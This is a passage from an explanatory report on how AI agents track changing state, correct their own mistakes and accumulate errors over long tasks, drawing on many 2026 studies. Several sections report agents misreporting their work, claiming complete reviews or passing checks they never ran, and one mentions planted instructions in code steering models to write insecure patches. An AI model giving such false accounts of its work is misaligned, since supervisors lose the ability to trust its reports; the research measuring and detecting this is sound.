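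Fan and colleagues designed StateMem to counter the same faulty strategies that generate this benchmark's traps, which gives it an advantage here. On the full LongMemEval, StateMem scored 65.6%, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash given the entire conversation (66.6%). It did much better on questions about the order and timing of events (62.4% compared with 39.1%), but somewhat worse on questions that combine several conversations, the type on which Fan and colleagues had found the most drift. It also takes a lot of computation, since it calls a language model after every message.

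#### An add-on for other memory systems

The same idea works without a permanent record. StateMemWrapper, the add-on version, only changes the prompt for the final answer. The model gets the whole conversation along with whatever another memory system has retrieved. Before it answers, it writes a history of the relevant values in at most 250 words, giving the original value, every change and the current value, with message numbers. It then applies four rules:

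- A later value replaces an earlier one.
- A standing rule outranks an earlier one-off decision.
- The model recalculates any number that depends on others.
- A fact holds until something replaces it or it expires.

Fan and colleagues added this prompt to six memory and search systems, each with two models, and tested them on 60 of the benchmark's questions. The share of correct answers rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. Much of this gain came from showing the model the whole conversation, which the six systems don't do on their own. A control prompt included the same conversation and had the same word limit, but asked only for a summary of the relevant information. Scores were 15 to 32 points higher with the structured history than with this summary. In the best case, the score rose from 33% for the memory system alone to 52% with the summary and 75% with the history.

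These 60 questions include a larger share of the easier anti-trap scenarios, so the 75% isn't comparable with StateMem's 36.3%. When Fan and colleagues ran StateMem on the same scenarios with Qwen-3.5-9B, it scored 28%, while the add-on scored at least 57% with each of the six systems. As long as the conversation fits into the context, reconstructing the current state when a question comes up seems to work better than maintaining a record throughout. But the benefit of the structure depends on the model and the task. On LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the history did no better overall than the plain summary.

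### Giving an agent an explicit belief state

StateMemBench only asks questions about conversations. An agent that acts also has to track what its actions have changed and what it hasn't found out yet. Decision theory has a formal version of such a picture, the belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world:

*b_t*(*s*) = *P*(*s_t* = *s* | *h_t*)

Here *s_t* is the true state at step *t*, and *h_t* is everything the agent has done and observed so far. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards and the agent finds one empty, the probability for each of the other three rises from 1/4 to 1/3. An exact belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision, so an agent that had one would never need to reread its earlier steps.

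Nobody can list every possible state of a hospital patient or a software project. Luo and colleagues therefore built PoS ("Progression of States"), a system in which the agent keeps a structured description instead of exact probabilities. The description covers the relevant objects and their current condition, the goal, and what the agent still has to find out and do. At each step, the agent picks one open item, takes an action and drafts an updated description.

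The same language model, in a separate checking role, then compares the draft with the evidence and looks for contradictions. If the draft describes a microwave as both open and closed, the agent has to resolve the contradiction before it continues. PoS also intervenes when the agent keeps acting without getting closer to the goal.

Luo and colleagues tested PoS in October 2026 with three recent models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, first with the plain history of earlier steps and then with PoS.

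| Task | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 |
| Long tasks with a specified result (LOCA-Bench) | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure (RCA-100) | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 |
| Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

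PoS also beat all four other methods in each of these comparisons. On household tasks, models that already did well gained less, but on software failures all three models improved by about 15 to 17 points. So explicit beliefs can help models that are considerably more capable than those in StateMemBench, at least on some tasks.

The check for contradictions matters most where the agent changes its surroundings. Without it, Qwen3.7-Plus lost 15 points on household tasks but less than one point on medical diagnosis, where the illness stays the same and the agent only collects evidence about it.

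These improvements require many more tokens. On the software failures, Qwen3.7-Plus used about 1.8 million tokens per case with PoS, five times as many as with the plain history. The agent itself used a fifth fewer, but writing and checking the descriptions used far more than this saved. With the same number of tokens, the plain agent could attempt each case five times, which may be a better use of them where a test can identify a correct attempt.

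### Training agents to hold accurate beliefs

Developers can also try to improve an agent's picture through training. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "belief drift" for a growing mismatch between an agent's picture of its environment and the environment itself. Belief drift is broader than state drift because it includes cases where the agent has not yet seen the fact that would correct its picture. It can also occur after the agent has seen that fact. For example, if an agent believes a key is in a certain box, opens the box, finds it empty and doesn't revise the belief, it may keep searching there.

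Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent only at the end of a task. If the agent fails, the reward doesn't show whether it had a wrong belief or chose a bad action. In Tang and colleagues' method, ReBel, the agent states its beliefs before each action as a list of true-or-false judgements. The next observation can confirm or contradict some of them, and the agent receives the reward

*r* = Σ *m_k* *C_k* / Σ *m_k*

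where *m_k* is 1 if the observation can check judgement *k* and 0 if it can't, and *C_k* is 1 if the observation supports the judgement. If an observation can check four judgements and supports three, the reward is 0.75. A judgement that nothing can check yet doesn't count against the agent. When evidence arrives later, the training credits the step at which the agent made the judgement.

ReBel also compares actions the agent took while holding the same beliefs. If one action led to a better result than another, the difference can't be due to the beliefs, so the training can reward the better action.

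Tang and colleagues tested ReBel on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Trained with ReBel, the model completed 93.2% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% after standard training that rewards only the final result. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it completed 75.1% of tasks, compared with 56.8% after standard training.

Rewarding accurate beliefs, the idea in the paper's title, accounted for the smallest part of ReBel's improvement. When Tang and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time, success on the household tasks rose from 60.9% to 78.1% once the agent had to write its beliefs down. Comparing actions under the same beliefs raised it to 93.0%, and the reward added the last 3.9 points. The main result varied by about as much between training runs, so it isn't clear that the reward contributes anything. The method also needs a list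 of relevant judgements in advance, which is feasible for a simulated kitchen but would be much harder for a software project where nobody knows beforehand what will matter.

### When details arrive one message at a time

A model can also form a wrong picture when the user adds information without changing any facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message. In one problem, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the user mentions melting, the answer seems to be 3 hours. With melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs 5 hours. If a model answers too early, its wrong answer stays in its context and can influence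 everything it writes afterwards.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 such conversations, covering six kinds of task, including programming, databases, mathematics and summaries. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, even though they could answer after each message and only their best answer counted.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. The models' performance in their best runs fell by 15%, and the gap between good and bad runs on the same task grew by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but they were much less reliable. They tended to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with wrong assumptions and then rely too much on their earlier answers.

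The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of the newer models lost just 10% to 20% on Python programming. The simulated user never changed its mind, and Laban suspects that losses would be larger with real users, who do.

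Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same method to 750 factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Their ten models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but no Claude or Gemini models. Splitting up the question lowered the average score by 17% when the models answered from their own knowledge, and by 11.7% when they could search a document collection using all the user's messages so far. These losses are smaller than in Laban's study, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved.

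Other benchmarks report lower scores later in a conversation, but these results are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first medical questions and 59.0 on later ones, but the later questions may have been harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents from November, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The judge didn't have the results of earlier tool calls, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported.

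The loss doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of language models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models without help from a stronger one. On mathematics problems that arrived in pieces, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the original models' performance on complete problems, which closed at least three quarters of the gap.

A model's own earlier replies can contribute to drift. In one type of task in *Hy-MultiTurn*, models drifted less when they saw only the user's messages, without their own replies. In another type, their replies helped them keep to conditions that were easy to overlook, so a harness can't simply delete them all. For conversations that have gone wrong, The Decoder reports that the researchers advise having the model summarise every request so far and starting a new conversation from that summary. This removes the earlier wrong answers from the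 context, but also any requirement the summary leaves out, so the user should check the summary before continuing.

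## Can models find and fix their own mistakes?

Models can fix some of their own mistakes without help, but they often can't tell which parts of their work are wrong. In a 2026 test of code review, one leading model repaired 21 of its own programs and broke 6, while another repaired 3 and broke 3. Agents also tend to overstate their work. In a sample of real coding-agent reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Models do better when a test or another external check shows them that something is wrong.

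### Four steps from a mistake to a fix

To correct a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, repair it and check the repair. In the clinic example, the failing test alerted the agent to the problem with the old table name, but nothing alerted it to the problem with the time zones.

Researchers call correction without an outside signal "intrinsic" self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a model that improves its work with external feedback may still be unable to recognise its own mistakes. Studies that mix the two kinds of correction can therefore make models look better at self-correction than they are.

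In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well review agents notice and locate bugs. They gave the agents 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed, but did not tell them that there was a bug. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards.

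The score counts only hits, so it doesn't show how many of the other comments were false alarms. The agents also rarely ran the code they were reviewing; Claude Opus 5 did so in under 10% of its turns. On private code from a large company, scores fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the project.

An agent can also find a fault and not fix it, as Liu and colleagues saw in their audit of failed runs. Agents in a six-day research project likewise ignored their own reviews.

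Agents sometimes skip the final check too. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with records of what they did. Six reports on newly built agents contained claims that were false according to the records. In four of these, the builder reported that code worked or had passed a check, although it had never run the final version. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

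### When does revising improve the result?

A model that revises its work can also break things that were right. Suppose a share *a* of its answers is right at first. Revision breaks a share *b* of the right answers and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.2, accuracy after revision is 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.8, the same as before. The model is four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, but this doesn't raise accuracy because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

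Revision improves accuracy only if the ratio of the repair rate to the breakage rate, *c*/*b*, is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 4 times the breakage rate, and at 95%, more than 19 times. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the better its judgement has to be for revision to help.

The errors that better models still make may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models already avoid the shallow errors.

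If a reliable external check shows which answers are wrong, the model can leave the right ones alone, so *b* falls to zero and every repair adds a correct answer.

Even a real rise in the score can come from formatting alone. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in an answer's content from changes in its format. If the first answer was right but the grading program couldn't read it, a revision that only fixes the format is scored as a corrected mistake.

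### Early results and training for correction

By 2023, several papers had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In those experiments, researchers had used the key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change it to a wrong one.

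When GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school mathematics problems without being told which were wrong, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When an answer key was used to identify the 9 wrong answers, GPT-4 corrected 4 of them, which raised its accuracy to 97.5%. It could fix some of its mistakes but couldn't tell which answers needed fixing. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

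Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in the earlier evidence. In a writing task with set constraints, the revision prompt had clearer instructions than the original prompt. When they put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Other studies had several copies of a model debate an answer, which takes many more responses than answering once. When debate and majority voting each used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on the school problems and voting scored 88.2%.

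*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the wider literature and found no study in which a model had corrected its own mistakes on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. Self-correction worked when models had reliable external feedback, on a few tasks unusually suited to it, or after large-scale training for it.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Google DeepMind for training models to correct their own errors. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after revising its answers. In revising, it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10% of its wrong ones.

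Showing the model examples of successful corrections didn't help much. One version learned from mistakes in other answers but did poorly at correcting its own, and others learned to leave their first answer almost unchanged. Rewarding only the final result can also teach a model to do this, because it can score well by giving its best answer first and then changing nothing.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The first stage trains the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's answers, so the model still has mistakes to practise correcting. The second stage trains both attempts and gives a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The trained model scored 60.0% on its first attempts and 64.4% after revision. Revision made only 2% of its right answers wrong and corrected 14.5% of its wrong ones.

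After training, the model revised better mainly because it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Revising lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Spoiling fewer correct answers accounts for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong ones accounts for the other 1.2. Training used an answer checker, but the finished model revised its work without one.

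### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error in two places.

In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter writes the wrong answer as the beginning of the model's own response, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own response without mentioning the error.

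The blind spot compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

It is 0 if the model does equally well in both and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own response. The table shows the percentages for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own response | Blind spot |
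|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57.2 |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 97.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | 87.7 | 57.6 | 34.4 |

The average blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 64.5% for 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning. Sonnet's blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, which it could certainly answer.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%. When the error was in their own response, their average accuracy rose from 50% to 96% on the trivial questions, from 18% to 80% on school problems and from 20% to 50% on the harder ones. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

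#### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often go back and question a step. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was close to zero and sometimes negative. Their training is a likely reason. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. Two large collections were written by reasoning models, and the typical example contained 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other.

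Tsui also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of reconsidering.

Today's leading agents run on reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure no longer describes them. Reasoning models catch many slips before they answer, which leaves fewer easy errors for a separate review to find. By the formula, that review then needs better judgement to be worthwhile.

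#### Is the ability present but inactive?

Tsui concludes that models can correct these errors but don't activate that ability. There is good evidence for this with planted errors, since the model solves the same problem when the error is in the user's message, and "Wait" adds no information about the answer. Tsui also directly shifted two small models' internal activity towards the pattern that occurs when the error is in the user's message. On school problems with the error in Llama's own response, this raised its accuracy from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

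But the two versions differ in more than who made the error. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 seems to expect a reply, whereas a response that already contains an answer may look finished. Nobody asks the model to check for errors in either version, so the test measures spontaneous correction. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

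The effect of "Wait" is also easy to overestimate. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so the model is always right to doubt it. The scores measure *c*, the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, but not *b*, the share of right answers that it would abandon if a harness added "Wait" every time.

The most serious objection is that the models hadn't made most of the errors themselves. A model that would never write 1 + 1 = 3 can easily recognize it as wrong. Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes that models had really made. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they could have caught. The rest may reflect a lack of knowledge, which a reminder wouldn't fix. The claim that models have an inactive ability to correct errors therefore holds for planted errors,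 but so far it explains only a small part of the mistakes that models make themselves.

### Current models as reviewers of code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewing draft solutions helps with 116 medium and hard programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could read the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. The table shows how many problems the models solved before and after the review, in July 2026.

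| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before | Repaired | Broken | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its wrong programs and broke 7% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude repaired 30% and broke 3%. Its repair rate was about 10.6 times its breakage rate, compared with about 9 times for GPT-5.5, but its accuracy did not change. Claude started at 91.4%, with about 10.6 right programs for every wrong one, so it broke as many programs as it repaired. There were only three of each, so the true effect could be a small gain or a small loss.

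Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done most of the checking in its first attempt, which took 86 seconds on average, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5. Among the revisions they read, helpful reviews tended to fix one flaw and keep the rest, whereas harmful ones often replaced a working method. One review deleted a small safeguard that the program needed for an unusual input. At least one repair changed only the formatting, by removing markings around the code that had prevented the grading program from reading it.

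The test may understate how much a review can help, because agents can usually run code. Reviewers also had to return a complete program every time, which may have encouraged needless changes. Even so, GPT-5.5's gain shows that the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer true as a general rule, though their diagnosis still holds because the benefit of a review depends on how well the reviewer can tell correct work from incorrect work.

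#### Grading one's own work

A model judges the same work more favourably when it appears in the conversation as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The models rated some patches in the conversation where they had written them, and others in a new conversation where a user presented the patch.

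The model's ratings best distinguished patches that passed the tests from patches that failed when it rated them in a new conversation. There, a randomly chosen passing patch had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The chance was 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous message, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same message. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones.

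In another test, the code contained planted instructions that led the model to write insecure patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own work. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The difference came from the patch's place in the conversation, which fits Tsui's results.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, so reasoning models still have this problem, although they largely no longer have the one Tsui described. The newest of the ten models that Khullar and colleagues tested was GPT-5, so the size of the effect in late-2026 models is unknown. A harness can avoid much of the bias by sending the work to a new conversation for review.

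#### Errors that a fresh reviewer also misses

A new conversation doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the fact that would expose the error. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested this in November with ten recent models. Each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half rested on a false assumption, and the other half were correct solutions to the same requests by the same models.

Seven of the reviewers, including four Claude models and Kimi K3, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Given a wrong solution and its correct counterpart, the models judged both correctly in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Strict reviewers therefore catch more errors mainly because they reject more solutions, whether correct or wrong.

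These results are much worse than the 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' study, probably because the tasks differ. A failing patch can contain a visible fault, whereas code built on a false assumption may be fully consistent with it. The reviewers also saw only limited information about each request.

Missing information may also explain why models correct their own mistakes much better on some tasks than on others. They can check their work against a stated condition, such as a word limit, but do much worse when they have to infer the condition.

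### Reports of work that an agent did not do

An agent's closing message is also a judgement of its own work, and the supervisor often relies on it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested whether such messages were accurate. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, for example to check the security of a billing service or to turn a team's backlog into a plan. They then compared each agent's report with the record of which files it had opened.

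Twelve models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though the files fit into every model's context window and reading a single line of a file was enough to count. The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In about half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another quarter it didn't mention the unread files.

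The table shows the results for seven models that each did 100 runs. Each row adds up to 100.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
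| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the collections. Agents that left files unread but claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time if they had read all the relevant lines and 2% of the time if they hadn't.

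In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to share the work with additional agents. The models covered more files, but when gaps remained, they failed to disclose them in at least 83% of runs.

Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to all agent work. Each false report contradicted the record in the agent's own context, but the comparison doesn't show why. The agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, or it may have presented partial work as complete.

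#### What real reports get wrong

False or overconfident claims are common in ordinary work too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested review agents, examined 435 agent reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted it or didn't fully support it. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of them.

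To see what goes wrong, they also collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had usually done the work it described. One agent tested a rebuilt plug-in with a simulated client and, when the test passed, told the user that the plug-in should start normally. It froze when the user tried it, because the test hadn't included the services that the real program depends on.

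Another agent reported that a fix was running and healthy on the live system. The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem typically took three more messages from the user and five to six minutes of recorded agent time. The average time was nearly 13 minutes, because some cases took much longer. These figures include only errors that users noticed.

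An agent that says it hasn't finished is probably right, and reports of success seem to be less reliable, though the sample is small. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted claims in nine final reports, and in all nine the agent said the work was complete. In another 21 reports, agents admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them.

#### Checking a report against the record

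A second model can find most of the unfaithful claims in a report if it has clear instructions and the full record. In the study of real reports, GPT-6 Astra was given a report and the record of the work before it, and was asked to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A checker built on the same model compares each claim in turn with the record and looks for the kinds of error the study had already found. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

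The same team developed the categories, labelled the reports and built the checker, so the checker may do less well elsewhere. It also compares a report only with what the agent did. If the clinic's agent had accurately reported that it replaced the calendar library and ran the tests, the checker would have found nothing wrong, and patients in other time zones would still have received the wrong appointment times.

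## How do mistakes add up over a long task?

Even a low error rate can ruin a long task. If an agent makes an average of one serious error per hundred steps and repairs none of them, it finishes a hundred-step task free of serious errors only 37% of the time. This figure is only a starting point, because real mistakes aren't independent. The evidence so far doesn't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In two six-day research projects in 2026, agents fixed almost every technical fault they met but never recovered from poor decisions they made on the first day.

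### A simple model of compounding errors

Suppose an agent has a probability *e* of making an error at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors. The task fails if even one error remains at the end. Each step leaves an unrepaired error with probability *e*(1 − *r*), so the chance of success after *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repairs nothing, 61% if it repairs half its errors and 90% if it repairs nine tenths. Repairing nine tenths of the errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But over 1,000 steps, the agent that repairs nine tenths succeeds only 37% of the time.

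The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally likely to go wrong, which is doubtful. One mistake often causes others. After state drift, for example, the clinic's agent may use the old table name in every script it writes. Repairs aren't independent either, because an agent that overlooks its own error once will probably overlook it again.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose agents make no errors on half of all hundred-step jobs and get 2% of steps wrong on the other half. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 57% of the jobs succeed, instead of the 37% expected if every job had that rate. All the failures are in the harder half, where only 13% of jobs succeed. A supervisor therefore can't judge how risky a particular job is from the average error rate alone.

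### Adding up numbers, one at a time

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave the models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that they could measure only how reliably the models carried out the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

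All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went longer without an error, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so the drop wasn't just due to wrong totals being carried forward. They considered two possible explanations, that the growing context makes the task harder and that the model's earlier errors lead it to make more.

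To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". Very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

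Training to predict the next token may explain this, because after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

In the simple model, a single unrepaired error fails the task, so self-conditioning does no further damage. Self-conditioning matters when a task can tolerate a few errors, or when someone finds the first error later and has to repair all the ones that followed.

#### What reasoning changed

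Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect in the test. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, not for continuing the text plausibly. Another possible reason is that the models' reasoning from earlier turns wasn't in the context, so they approached each turn afresh. For models that didn't reason, removing the earlier turns from the context helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

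Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

If errors are independent, those results imply about one error in 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 9,750 for GPT-5. Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task that a model can finish. A test of single additions would make the two models look almost equal, at 99.8% and 99.99%, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

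A real agent would write a short program to add the numbers, and real work involves choices that this test deliberately removed. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the simulated household and online shop used in other agent research. But the models they tested date from 2025, and today's leading agents run on reasoning models, which did not show the effect in the main experiment.

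A larger study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026), analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results best fit the simple model, in which each extra step reduces the chance of success by the same factor. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failed abruptly.

According to the paper, when an agent passes a test of typical length, a company learns almost nothing about what will happen twenty steps later. This is true for the abrupt failures, but when the success rate falls by a constant factor with each step, the company can forecast it from a precise measurement at one length. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time over 20 steps should succeed about 90% of the time over 40.

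### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes instead of by the number of steps. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster than experts.

Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America, METR had added much longer tasks by November, when the best models could do about a week's work.

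The figures are uncertain, especially for the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the agent could already do most of the tasks and few of them were very long. In January, the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other times were estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in these human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

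A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of dependable work. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only two to three hours.

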